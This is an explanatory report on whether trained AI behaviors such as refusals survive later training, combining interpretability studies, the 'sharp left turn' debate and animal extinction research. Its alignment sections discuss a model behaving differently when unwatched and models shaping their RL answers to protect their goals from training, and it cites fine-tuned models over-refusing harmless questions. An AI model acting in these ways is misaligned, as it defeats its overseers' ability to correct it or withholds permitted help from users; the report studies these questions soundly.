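# Continued Reinforcement, One-Time Shaping and the Survival of Trained Behavior

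## What does it mean for a trained behavior to survive a reorganization?

A learning system can acquire a behavior through continued reinforcement or one-time shaping. Under continued reinforcement, training keeps rewarding the behavior for as long as the system keeps changing. Under one-time shaping, the behavior is trained in one stage and not afterward. The difference matters when the system changes how it works inside, so that a new mechanism takes over a job that an older one did. Psychologists and evolutionary biologists have long studied closely related problems, such as what happens to a rat's lever pressing when the lever stops delivering food. The problem is now a practical one in AI safety because developers often train a language model to behave safely in a fairly short stage and then go on training it for other things.

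Suppose a developer wants a chatbot that won't help anyone build a bomb. The developer starts with a model that already writes fluent text and briefly trains it on harmful requests paired with refusals, after which it does well in tests. A much longer stage of training on mathematics and code follows, in which an automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong. This stage includes no requests for help building a bomb, so it neither rewards nor penalizes refusal. The question is whether the finished model still refuses.

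Sometimes a trained behavior mostly does not survive. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary chat models with the "reasoning" models that developers made from them by further training. In the headline comparison, accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 49.8% to 70.8%. The safety score, which is one minus the share of harmful requests that a model carries out in a test (the attack success rate), fell from 80% to 20%, although nobody had set out to remove the refusals. The 60-point drop is probably not typical, since it covers only models made by distillation (training a model to imitate a stronger one), and the other measures in the headline chart come from other kinds of training.

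### How training changes a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, together with a fixed procedure that uses them to guess the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training adjusts the weights. For each token, the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A guess of 50% costs about 0.69 and a guess of 1% costs about 4.6. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights would change the loss fastest, and each training step moves the weights a little way against it:

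new weights = old weights − (learning rate × gradient of the loss)

The loss in that formula is computed on the current data, so if the data contains no harmful requests, the loss doesn't measure how the model handles them. Training may still change the weights that produce refusals, because those weights also affect other behaviors, but the changes are made to reduce the loss on the current data.

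In reinforcement learning, the model learns from a score instead of a given text. It writes its own answers, and a checker or a second model assigns each one a reward. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical version, used for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and training weights each answer by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Suppose it writes eight answers to a mathematics problem, three of them correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.375, so training makes the three correct answers more likely, with a weight of 0.625 each, and the five wrong ones less likely, with a weight of 0.375 each. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every difference is zero and so is the gradient, and the developers discard the group.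 Reward therefore strengthens or weakens a behavior only where that behavior affects the score.

Olmo 3 is useful here because its developers published the data for every stage, so anyone can count the safety examples. The stages run in the usual order:

- Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text.
- Midtraining, on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge.
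- Post-training, which in the "thinking" models has three steps. The model imitates example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then learns to prefer the better of two answers (preference tuning), then goes through reinforcement learning.

About 90,000 of the smaller thinking model's 2.27 million fine-tuning examples, roughly 4%, concern safety, as do about 11,900 of its 200,000 preference-tuning examples. The reinforcement learning set has about 105,000 prompts covering mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, but not safety. Ettinger and colleagues also left out a once-standard penalty for drifting away from the model that entered the reinforcement learning stage. That penalty would have given some reinforcement to everything the earlier model did, including its refusals.

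On paper, this is the developer's case from above, or close to it. Yet the larger Olmo model's safety score rose from 65.3 before reinforcement learning to 68.8 after 750 steps and 83.6 after 2,300 steps, even though refusals had supposedly lost their reward. One possible reason is the chat category, where another language model graded the answers. If the grader scores a sensible refusal higher than a harmful answer, it rewards safety without anyone labeling it as such. Practice at following instructions may also have carried over to the safety tests. It is hard to distinguish the two explanations from the scores alone, but either way, a training set with no safety category can still affect safety. What matters is the training signal, meaning whatever updates the model, and the names developers give their datasets are only a rough guide to it.

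### Behavior, mechanism and motive

A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. Kini and colleagues found that chat models refused 0.52% of harmless questions about everyday ethics, while models fine-tuned on reasoning examples refused 82.73%. The fine-tuned models still refuse requests, but they have lost the disposition to refuse only harmful ones.

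A reorganization happens when a new internal mechanism takes over work that an older one did. This occurs during ordinary training. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) follows one grammatical skill, matching a verb to its subject as in "the keys to the cabinet are", through the training of Pythia-1b, an open model with copies saved at many points in training. At step 512 of 143,000 the model could not do it. By step 2,000 it got 99.0% of test pairs right, and at the end it still got 94.8%.

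The model's internal mechanism kept changing. To find the parts responsible, Yao and colleagues replaced a part's activity with its average value and checked whether the preference for the correct verb collapsed. They also swapped activity between a singular and a plural sentence to see whether the verb changed too. Early in training, two attention heads (components that carry information from one position in a text to another) brought the subject's number to the verb's position, but later a different head did this. The neurons that register the number at the subject changed less. Of the 21 that mattered most at step 18,000, 18 were still among the key neurons at the end, though they now passed their information to a different head.

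Whether a mechanism persists through training depends on how finely one describes it. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, studied induction heads, which let a model continue a repeated pattern: having seen A followed by B, it predicts B the next time A appears. In three models of about a billion active parameters, the set of induction heads present when the skill formed overlapped with the final set by only about a third. Xu then disabled the heads that had dropped out of the set and found that some no longer mattered. Others had moved to a neighboring step of the same computation, detecting repeated tokens, and the skill still depended on them, so the low overlap overstates the turnover. Tigges and colleagues' *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) describes a head in a small Pythia model that loses its function late in training just as another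 head picks it up, and argues that the algorithm stays the same even though the heads carrying it out change.

Grammar and repeated patterns turn up in nearly all text, so the loss never stopped rewarding either skill. These studies therefore show that a behavior can outlast the parts that first produced it while the reward continues, but they include no case in which the reward stopped.

The motive, the internal reason that produces a behavior, can also change. Two models might both refuse the bomb request, one because people would get hurt and the other because refusals have scored well with graders. The developer's tests can't distinguish them, because the models behave differently only in situations the tests missed, such as when a model has good evidence that nobody is grading. This differs from the shuffling of attention heads in Pythia, which can leave the model's behavior the same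 in every situation.

People often confuse these three kinds of persistence and treat evidence for one as evidence for another. A steady refusal rate is evidence that the behavior lasted, but it is only weak evidence that the mechanism did, as the grammar case shows, and even weaker evidence that the motive did. A motive can even outlast the behavior it produced. People's taste for sweetness once led them to ripe fruit and now leads them to candy.

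### The claim, and what would count against it

The claim under examination has two halves, and one could be true without the other.

The rebuilding half concerns continued reinforcement. If the training signal goes on rewarding a behavior during and after a reorganization, whatever mechanism takes over should come to produce that behavior too. (Why a new mechanism would do so takes an argument of its own.)

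In one-time shaping, a behavior is trained in one stage and then no longer reinforced, so nothing makes the new mechanism reproduce it after a reorganization. The behavior may still last for years, either because nothing disturbs it or because the new training happens to support it, as may have happened with Olmo 3.

An experiment on both halves could first train a model on two unrelated dispositions, such as refusing to help with weapons and admitting when it does not know an answer, until both are equally reliable. The model would then train on mathematics and code for long enough that an analysis like that of Yao and colleagues could confirm that new components have taken over. During this second stage, a small share of the training would keep rewarding one disposition, and none would reward the other. Half of the runs would swap which disposition is rewarded, so that any difference in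 difficulty between the two cancels out.

If the rebuilding half is right, the disposition that is still rewarded should end up about as strong as it began, perhaps after a dip, even if disabling the original components no longer harms it. If that disposition kept collapsing and never recovered despite regular reward, that would be evidence against the rebuilding half. The no-protection half is harder to test because it allows more outcomes. The disposition that is no longer rewarded should do worse on average and vary a good deal from run to run and from one kind of later training to another. A single survival does not refute this, but it would be strong evidence against it if the unrewarded disposition survived as reliably as the rewarded one across many runs and many kinds of later training.

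Losing the behavior after a reorganization would not settle the question either. Any long stretch of training moves the weights, and a disposition that is no longer reinforced might fade from that movement alone, without a new mechanism. Separating the two causes would require comparison runs with as many updates but little reorganization, which are hard to arrange because long training tends to bring both. Even clear results for both the reinforced and the unreinforced disposition would describe only behavior and leave the motive open.

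### The sharp left turn

The worry behind these experiments predates them. Its best-known statement is *A central AI alignment problem*, a 2022 post by Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Soares expects that some AI system will eventually become very capable far outside the situations it was trained in, and that its alignment (the properties that make it do what its developers want) will not carry over. He calls this a "sharp left turn".

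Soares illustrates this with a fictional company, OpenMind, that trains its systems in video games and simulations. The systems learn to let designated operators remove them from a game, to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft and to give good answers to moral dilemmas. The staff conclude that alignment is easy. Then one system makes a leap in capability, and its training to accept shutdown fails while its training to think accurately holds. Soares argues that many different tasks teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking, so a learner tends to arrive at them from almost any starting point. He sees no comparable pull on the system's goals. Worse, a capable system with nearly any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, which works against the training to accept shutdown.

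Steven Byrnes's review *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* quotes Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky on this asymmetry. He argues that when a system has a wrong belief, reality "hits back" because its predictions fail and training corrects them. Nothing similar happens to a goal that produces good behavior on every test and bad behavior elsewhere. In this report's terms, accuracy gets continued reinforcement from the world, while good aims get it only where someone checks.

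The threat model consists of three claims. The first is that capabilities generalize far, into domains nobody trained for. The second is that alignment techniques that worked before stop working during the transition. The third is that humans cannot step in, either because they do not notice in time or because they cannot fix the problem fast enough. Soares's argument for the second claim relies on human evolution. Natural selection favored apes that left more descendants, yet the humans who evolved from them enjoy food and sex for their own sake and invented condoms. But other human traits survived the same transition. People still care about friendship and status after the arrival of language and writing, and one explanation is that selection favored those traits throughout and so kept rebuilding them.

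How persuasive Soares is depends partly on how much checking one expects. Byrnes, who is mostly pessimistic, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. He traces some of the disagreement to different assumptions about how autonomous or closely supervised the systems will be. Close supervision is more or less continued reinforcement. Soares wrote in advance that a model's skill at answering moral questions would be little evidence either way, so good behavior from present models is unlikely to change his mind. A grammar circuit changing heads is also very different from the leap he describes.

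Of the three, the one about humans being unable to step in is the most awkward for the claim about reinforcement, because continued reinforcement is itself a way of stepping in. Someone, or some automatic grader, has to keep judging the behavior, and the judgments have to reach whichever mechanism now produces it. If the new ability comes from something that training updates don't change, such as notes that a system writes to itself and reads back later, the developer could keep rewarding refusals every day and have very little effect on what the system does.

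## Why would a new mechanism reproduce a behavior that is still being rewarded?

Training keeps no record of which components are supposed to produce a behavior. When a new mechanism takes over and gets some outputs wrong, the loss on those outputs rises, and later updates change the new mechanism until the outputs improve. The argument has four premises:

1. Each update changes the weights in a direction that lowers the loss on the current data, regardless of which components produced the output.
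2. The current data still include the situations in which the behavior matters, so losing the behavior there raises the loss.
3. The new mechanism is able to produce the behavior, and a series of small changes to the weights can get it to do so.
4. These changes strengthen the behavior faster than the rest of training weakens it.

If all four conditions hold, the behavior should return to roughly its old strength, whatever mechanism now produces it. The first is close to a definition of gradient training, so there is little to dispute, but any of the other three can fail.

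### A worked example

Take the chatbot that should refuse to help build a bomb. Suppose the model gives each harmful request a refusal score *s* and refuses with probability

sigmoid(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Two features (patterns of internal activity that respond to harmful requests) contribute to the score. Each contributes its size, meaning how strongly it responds, times a weight that training can change:

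s = (old size × old weight) + (new size × new weight)

At first the old feature has size 1 and weight 3, and the new one has weight 0, so s = 3 and the model refuses 95% of harmful requests. Then long training on mathematics and code changes how the model represents requests, and the old feature shrinks to a tenth of its size. Now s = 0.3 and the model refuses only 57%. The new feature has size 1 and could replace the old one, but its weight is still 0.

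Suppose the training data still contain some harmful requests with refusal as the right answer. The loss on each is −log sigmoid(s), and with a learning rate of 0.1, each of these safety updates raises the new weight by

0.1 × (1 − sigmoid(s))

The part in parentheses is the chance that the model complies, so the corrections are large while the model often complies and tiny once it rarely does. The first update adds about 0.043 to the score, and the last ones add about 0.005. Treating the updates as continuous, the number needed to get from 0.3 back to 3 is

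10 × [(3 − 0.3) + (e^3 − e^0.3)] ≈ 10 × (2.7 + 18.7) = 214

| Refusal rate | Safety updates needed | Training steps, if one update in 100 is a safety update |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 37 | 3,700 |
| 90% | 95 | 9,500 |
| 95% | 214 | 21,400 |

More than half of the training goes into recovering the last five points of the refusal rate. A developer who tested the model 3,000 steps after the reorganization would find it complying with more than a fifth of harmful requests, even though training had rewarded refusal the whole time. Training also adjusts the old feature's weight, but because the feature is a tenth of its former size, its contribution grows only a hundredth as fast. Without safety updates, the new weight stays at 0 and the refusal rate never recovers.

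A real model has no single refusal score, and its features overlap. But the example makes the conditions concrete, since each corresponds to a quantity that could be too small.

### Language models do replace mechanisms while performance holds

The best examples come from in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given several words paired with their opposites, a model can supply the opposite of the next word. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares two mechanisms for this in 12 language models. Induction heads continue repeated patterns, while function vector heads carry a compact representation of the task. Adding that representation to the model's activity on another prompt can get the model to do the task even if that prompt has no useful examples.

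In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and accuracy on the tasks began to rise at about the same time. Function vector heads appeared around step 16,000, and accuracy kept rising. In the finished models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while keeping the strongest function vector heads hurt accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling function vector heads hurt it a lot. Many function vector heads had started out as induction heads, but none became induction heads later.

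This looks like an instance of premise 1. Examples in a prompt help to predict the text that follows, so the loss presumably rewarded the skill throughout, and a better mechanism took it over without any visible collapse. The evidence is weakest for the early period, because the claim that induction heads were once mainly responsible for the skill is inferred from timing. Yin and Steinhardt also consider the possibility that the heads in transition were performing both functions at once.

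Sometimes the old parts even start to hurt performance. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) follows three attention heads in one layer during pretraining. Two of them helped with a task early in training, but by step 32,000 removing either one improved the model's result.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) provides a cleaner test. It trained small networks until they learned a task, then changed only the learning rule, keeping the task and data fixed. Within 5,000 epochs (passes through the training data), a measure of how evenly the components shared the work rose from 0.613 to 0.991, with test accuracy at 0.997. Networks that kept the original rule stayed at about 0.61, so longer training alone did not cause the change.

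### The signal has to cover the relevant situations

Suppose the chatbot's new mechanism uses one feature for harmful requests in conversation and another for harmful steps in a long task, such as deleting somebody's files. If all the safety examples are conversations, training on them will restore refusal in conversation but leave the other feature's weight at 0. If the developer's tests are also conversations, they will show a full recovery.

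Something similar happened when Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained small networks on sequences of eight labeled pictures of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth picture that the network had to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so a network could copy the label from a match. It could also memorize each character's label, because the labels never changed during training.

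To see which strategy a network used, the experimenters relabeled the characters 0 or 1 at random, which makes memorized labels useless. Accuracy on this test rose well above chance and then declined, while the loss on the training task kept decreasing. An earlier experiment with the same settings stopped after 500,000 steps, too early to show the decline, whereas most of the new runs lasted 50 million. The ability faded in networks of every depth tested, although a penalty on large weights seemed to preserve it.

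So the rewarded behavior, giving the right label on training sequences, survived the change of mechanism, but the model stopped reading new labels from the prompt. Training had rewarded reading labels from the prompt only as one way of getting the familiar labels right, and it no longer maintained that behavior once memory produced those labels better.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, examined the inner workings of a two-layer version. Its final strategy was a hybrid in which the network recalls the label that went with a character in training, but gives it only if that label also appears in the prompt. During the switch, the second layer barely changed, while the first layer's attention heads took on a different role. In-context learning lasted when the researchers made the matching picture in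 the prompt identical to the one in question, which removed the disadvantage of reading from the prompt.

Both of these papers attribute the fading at least partly to competition between mechanisms for room inside the network. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, show that it can happen without any such competition. They studied a simpler problem in which each task is a hidden list of numbers β, the prompt gives examples of the form y = β·x + noise, and the model must predict y for a new x. Training uses a fixed pool of tasks. The best strategy for the training data is therefore to work out which known tasks fit the prompt and average their predictions, giving task *t* the weight

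exp(−E_t / 2ε²)

where E_t is the task's total squared error on the prompt's examples and ε² is the variance of the noise. The best strategy for new tasks is ordinary regression on the examples in the prompt.

Turnbull and Simon prove that the regression strategy is approximately a simplified version of the memorizing one. A model that learns simple patterns before complicated ones will therefore pass through the general regression strategy on its way to the memorizing one. With 16 training tasks, error on those tasks fell steadily, while error on new tasks fell and then rose. These results came from kernel machines, a type of model that has fixed features and can't form circuits.

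The number of tasks mattered less than one might expect. In one experiment, four carefully balanced tasks kept a model general through a billion training samples. In another, transformers trained on 256 tasks stayed general throughout the run when the experimenters removed one statistical irregularity from the set (its kurtosis, roughly how heavy the tails of a distribution are). It is very uncertain whether refusals work the same way. If they do, a small safety set could teach a model to refuse many kinds of harmful requests, as long as no narrower rule fits the set better, while a large set of near-identical bomb requests might not.

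It is less clear how much of this applies to large language models. Singh and colleagues (2023) did not test any, and they note that natural language has features that delay the fading, such as a huge vocabulary in which most words are rare. In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a full language model on various collections of prompts and could elicit similar shifts between using the prompt and using memory.

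### The new mechanism has to be able to produce the behavior

In the refusal example, the new feature responded to harmful requests as strongly as the old one once had. If the strength of its response were 0.1 instead of 1, recovery would take about 21,400 safety updates rather than 214, because the number of updates scales with the inverse square of that strength. If it didn't respond to harmful requests at all, updating its weight wouldn't help, and training would first have to build a suitable feature.

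Being able to produce a behavior in principle is not enough, either. In 2025, Singh and colleagues trained their two-layer network on sequences whose labels changed every time, so that it could succeed only by reading the prompt. The network had learned this strategy on other data, so it had the capacity for it, yet it got stuck for a long time. It learned quickly when the experimenters gave it the second-layer weights of a network that had finished the ordinary training.

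They then took second-layer weights from a network trained only on the rival strategy. Weights taken after roughly 10 million to 32 million training sequences allowed in-context learning to develop, but earlier and later ones did not. A new mechanism may therefore be easy to adapt for a while and then become too specialized. They also moved networks that had fully learned the rival strategy back to data on which either strategy works, and in-context learning did not return. This is probably because the networks' answers were already right, which left little error to correct, as in the slow last stage of the refusal example.

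Weak models also have less capacity to repair a lost skill. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, the Pythia models generally kept their skills once they had learned them. The one marked decline was in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, which got worse at matching verbs to subjects late in training even though ordinary text constantly rewards that skill. This result fits the explanation, but one small model is thin evidence.

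### Repair has to outpace loss

So far the example assumes that training on mathematics and code lowers *s* only once. Suppose instead that it lowers *s* by 0.0002 at every step. With one safety update in 100, the average gain per step is 0.001 times the chance that the model complies. Gain and loss balance when that chance is 20%, so the refusal rate settles at 80%. Doubling the share of safety updates raises that rate to 90%. If the other training lowered *s* by more than 0.001 a step, the regular reward could not offset the loss, and refusals would disappear.

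The speed of the reorganization matters for the same reason, and it is part of why Soares's "sharp left turn" is worrying. If the old feature shrank evenly over 27,000 steps instead of all at once, repair would keep pace and the refusal rate would not drop below 90%. A developer might never notice the change.

Relative learning speed also helps determine which mechanism a real network uses. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes networks that either memorize their training data or learn a general rule, depending on how diverse the data are. When the experimenters slowed learning in the part of the network responsible for the general rule, the network needed more diverse data to learn the rule instead of memorizing.

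Some evidence also suggests that continued training can replace mechanisms without settling on good new ones. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) examines language models that continue pretraining on text similar to what they had already learned from. The circuits that recall facts changed sharply within the first epoch and kept changing. Performance on the facts rose and fell over ten epochs and was best at the seventh. Perhaps any one fact comes up too rarely for training to repair its recall steadily. The same would be true of safety examples that make up a small part of a training set.

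### Why did human values outlast language and culture?

Some alignment researchers have cited the fact that people still care about their friends as a reason to hope that an AI system with good goals could keep those goals through a sudden jump in capability. But if natural selection continued to maintain such values after language and writing arrived, as the same researchers allow, people's own efforts may have contributed little to preserving them.

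In *Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn* (2022), alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis defends the more hopeful view that an AI's goals would survive a sharp left turn. Ruthenis accepts that most safety techniques would break, including anything that relies on human feedback, along with shallow trained properties such as truthfulness. But Ruthenis argues that a capable agent acts to keep its goals. People try to protect their values from future change, and an AI that understood its own training would do the same. If Ruthenis is right, a safe goal needs no outside reinforcement after the sharp left turn, and the hard part is getting it into the system beforehand.

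The underlying argument is older, and the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) credits it to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. An agent is more likely to achieve its goal if its future versions still pursue that goal, so agents with almost any goal have a reason to protect it. For example, someone devoted to curing malaria has a reason to refuse a pill that would make them indifferent to malaria.

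Philosophers have since weakened this argument. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), J. Dmitri Gallow argues that randomly chosen desires produce a bias toward preserving one's desires, but no guarantee. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) goes further, arguing that instrumental rationality (choosing effective means to one's ends) does not require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that has given up a goal is not failing to pursue it. But an agent that still has the goal can see good reasons to protect it, so I don't think this rules out Ruthenis's prediction, though it does make it less certain.

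The replies to Ruthenis's post mostly dispute its historical claims. One commenter points out that people 500 years ago burned cats alive for entertainment and would have run the galaxy very badly by modern standards. The commenter argues that people who say human values survived are counting only the ones that did, such as love and laughter. Another answers that many apparent differences in values are different strategies for getting the same things, including safety and prosperity. A third asks whether there is reason to think that any specific value persisted. In reply, Ruthenis weakens the claim but maintains that Stone Age and modern people would agree on what makes all humans happy if they had thousands of years to think about it.

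The first commenter also says that tastes in breakfast are more stable than opinions about the galaxy because they depend more on learning signals that all humans share. Byrnes's *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* describes these signals as innate drives, such as a liking for sweet food and an aversion to pain, which reward and punish the brain's learning throughout life. Children who grow up in a new culture therefore learn under much the same reward as their ancestors did. That would explain why the values closest to the drives survived best, without anyone having to defend them.

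Byrnes also gives examples that don't fit goal preservation well. People take Ozempic because they dislike their hunger and Adderall because they dislike how their attention works. They are protecting some of their wants by changing others, and it is hard to predict which ones they will keep.

Even if Ruthenis is right about agents in general, the argument gives little reason to expect the chatbot's refusals to last. They may be a habit with no goal behind them, in which case there is nothing to protect them. And a goal can't change a gradient just by being there. During supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from text that somebody else has chosen, so its goals have no obvious way to affect the updates. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers that training then strengthens or weakens, so a model that understood this could try to answer in ways that left its goals alone,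 a strategy that would work equally well for good and bad goals.

People who deliberately preserve their values tend to arrange for those values to be reinforced. A commenter on Ruthenis's post mentions the Amish as a group that guards against drift, and Amish communities do this through rules, schooling and the daily approval of their neighbors. An AI that tried to keep its goals this way would need some control over its own training signal, which most developers would be very reluctant to give it.

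## What happens to an animal's learned behavior when reinforcement stops?

Unlike an Amish community, which arranges its own reinforcement, a laboratory rat depends on the experimenter to start and stop the food, so animal experiments show fairly clearly what happens to a behavior after the reward ends. Psychologists have two standard ways of training an animal. In instrumental conditioning, the animal's own action brings the reward, as when a rat presses a lever for food. In Pavlovian conditioning, a signal such as a tone comes before food or a shock whatever the animal does, and the animal begins to respond to the signal, for example by freezing at a tone that has preceded shocks.

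Reinforcement can stop in two ways. The experimenter can leave the rat in the box with the lever and disconnect the food, or can move the rat to its home cage for a month. Psychologists call the first procedure extinction, and use the same word for the decline in behavior that follows. The home cage has no lever, so the rat cannot learn there that pressing no longer produces food. The chatbot that trains on mathematics and code without seeing a harmful request is closer to the rat in the home cage, except that the chatbot is learning a great deal in the meantime.

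### A month without practice

Charles, Moriarty and colleagues (2025), in *Robust renewal after extinction of remotely acquired Pavlovian conditioning*, gave 32 rats five pairings of a 20-second tone with a brief shock to the feet. The next day, half of the rats began extinction, in which the tone played without the shock. The other half first spent 27 days in their home cages, with no tones or shocks. When the tone returned, the two groups froze about equally, so the delay caused no detectable loss of fear. Their fear then declined at a similar rate during extinction.

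But it may well have changed how the rats' brains produced the fear. Earlier studies that Charles and colleagues cite found that rats need certain parts of the cortex to retrieve a fear they learned about a month ago, but not one they learned a few days ago. If so, the behavior survived something like a reorganization in the brain without any further shocks, which would count against a strong version of the claim that unreinforced behavior has no protection.

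I don't think it refutes the claim. The brain areas that first supported the fear may have remained largely responsible for it, and Charles and colleagues did not examine the rats' brains. Many neuroscientists also think that the brain replays recent experiences during sleep, so a rat would get some practice at remembering even in an empty cage. A language model gets no such replay unless a developer puts old examples back into the training data.

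### What the standard learning rule predicts

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the best-known mathematical account of conditioning in 1972. Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022), in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, give a version in which each cue *i* has a weight w_i, and the animal's prediction of the shock is the sum of the weights of the cues that are present:

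ŷ = Σ f_i × w_i

Here f_i is 1 if the cue is present and 0 if it is absent. After each trial, every weight changes by

λ × f_i × (y − ŷ)

where y is 1 if the shock came and 0 if it did not, and λ is the learning rate. The term in parentheses is the animal's surprise, so an animal that predicts the outcome perfectly learns nothing.

If λ = 0.3 and a tone's weight starts at 0, five pairings with shock raise the weight to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66, 0.76 and 0.83. Once the shocks stop, each tone removes 30% of the remaining weight, giving 0.58, 0.41, 0.29, 0.20 and 0.14. After 15 tones without a shock the weight is 0.004, and in the model a rat with that weight is practically the same as one that was never trained, so extinction is unlearning. In the home cage the tone is absent, so f is 0 and the weight can't change, which agrees with the 27-day result.

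The rule is also a small case of gradient training. If the loss is half the squared error, ½(y − ŷ)², its gradient with respect to w_i is −f_i × (y − ŷ), and one step against that gradient is exactly the Rescorla-Wagner update. This connection makes it important to know whether the rule is right to predict unlearning. According to *The computational nature of memory modification* (2017), researchers widely accept that it is not.

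### Extinguished behavior comes back

When reinforcement stops, a learned response weakens, but it can recover without further training. In *Conditioned Reflexes*, Pavlov (1927) describes a lecture demonstration with a dog that had learned that the sound of a metronome meant food. He sounded the metronome for 30 seconds at a time, every two minutes, without feeding the dog. By the last trial, the dog took 13 seconds to start salivating and produced 3 drops. When he sounded the metronome again after a 23-minute break without food, the dog began after 5 seconds and produced 6 drops. Psychologists call this spontaneous recovery. Pavlov concluded that extinction, the weakening of the response, must inhibit the reflex through a second process rather than destroy it.

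Pavlov also wrote that well-established reflexes always return to full strength sooner or later. The evidence in people is less consistent. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* (2026) describes experiments in which fear recovered less after two or four weeks than after one day.

The evidence is stronger for renewal, the return of a behavior when the animal leaves the place where extinction happened. Charles and colleagues trained their rats in one chamber and carried out extinction in another with a different smell, floor and lighting, playing the tone 60 times over four days without a shock. They then tested each rat in both chambers. On the first tone, 30 of the 32 rats froze more in the original chamber. In a second experiment, they tested 32 more rats in the extinction chamber and in a third chamber where no rat had ever received a shock, and 29 froze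 more in the third chamber. Leaving the extinction chamber was enough to bring back the fear, even when the rats did not return to the place where they had learned it.

Continuing extinction after the behavior has stopped does not seem to do much to prevent its return. *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* (Bouton, 2002) reviews decades of such work, much of it from Bouton's own laboratory. In one experiment, rats' fear disappeared after about 20 extinction trials, but it still returned in the original chamber even after 84. Instrumental behavior also returns. Rats that had pressed a lever for a mixture of heroin and cocaine stopped pressing over 20 sessions without the drugs in a different chamber. Back in the original chamber, they pressed about as often as they had at the start of extinction.

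The third effect is reinstatement, which Rescorla studied with Donald Heth in the 1970s. In a typical experiment, a rat learns to fear a tone, loses the fear through extinction, and then receives a few shocks without the tone. When the tone is played again, often 24 hours later, the rat fears it again. Bouton's laboratory found that the fear returned only when the rat received the extra shocks in the chamber later used for the test. A general increase in fear alone doesn't explain reinstatement, because the same shocks have far less effect on a fear that has never gone through extinction.

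An animal can often relearn an extinguished behavior faster than it first learned it, much as a language model that has stopped refusing can regain the habit from a few safety examples. Bouton cites an experiment by Napier and colleagues in which rabbits relearned to blink at a signal significantly faster than other rabbits learned to do so for the first time. After many extinction trials, though, rats can relearn a fear more slowly than they first learned it, even when other tests show that the original learning remains. Slow relearning is therefore not good evidence that the original learning is gone.

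In Bouton's account, extinction gives the signal a second meaning without removing the first. The animal then uses the context to tell which meaning applies, just as people react differently to a shout of "Fire!" in a movie theater and in a shooting gallery. Rats that learn to fear a tone in one chamber fear it just as much in a new one, but what they later learn, that the tone is harmless, depends heavily on where they learn it.

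If language models worked the same way, the chatbot's refusals would be weaker than the habits it learned from pretraining on web text, because it learned the refusals second. Refusal training might have suppressed the habit of continuing any text, including harmful text, and that habit could return in an unfamiliar kind of conversation. The comparison with rats is only an analogy, but a version of the same worry follows from the Rescorla-Wagner rule itself.

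### Why a gradient rule can hide a behavior without erasing it

Paskewitz and colleagues argue that the rule predicts complete unlearning only if the model leaves out the surroundings. If the extinction chamber is included as a cue, its weight starts at 0, while the tone's starts at 0.83. Each tone without a shock then lowers both weights by the same amount, until the tone's weight is about 0.42, the chamber's is about −0.42, and the prediction is zero. The rat then shows no fear in that chamber, but the tone still has half its old weight anywhere else.

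More extinction in the same chamber would not reduce the remaining half either, because the rat's prediction there is already correct and leaves no error to learn from. That would explain why, in one study that Bouton cites, 100 extinction trials left just as much renewal as 20. A developer who tested refusals in only one kind of conversation could miss a similar effect, just as an experimenter who never moved the rat would miss the renewal.

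This simple version wrongly predicts that a chamber with a negative weight will work as a general safety signal and calm a rat that hears some other frightening sound there. Charles and colleagues taught their rats to fear a click, then played it in both the extinction chamber and the original one. The rats froze about equally in both. Paskewitz and colleagues can account for such results with an extra feature that is active only when a particular sound and a particular chamber occur together, so the rat learns that that tone is harmless in that chamber.

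Some extinction may erase the original learning. *The Role of the Entorhinal Cortex in Extinction* (2008) describes experiments in which rats spent longer in the place where they had once been shocked, and their avoidance did not readily return. How reinforcement ends may also matter. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* (2013) found that fear was less likely to return when shocks became rarer little by little than when they stopped at once. One interpretation is that an animal treats an abrupt stop as a new situation and forms a new memory, leaving the old one intact, while a gradual change makes it revise the old memory.

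### Behavior rewarded only some of the time

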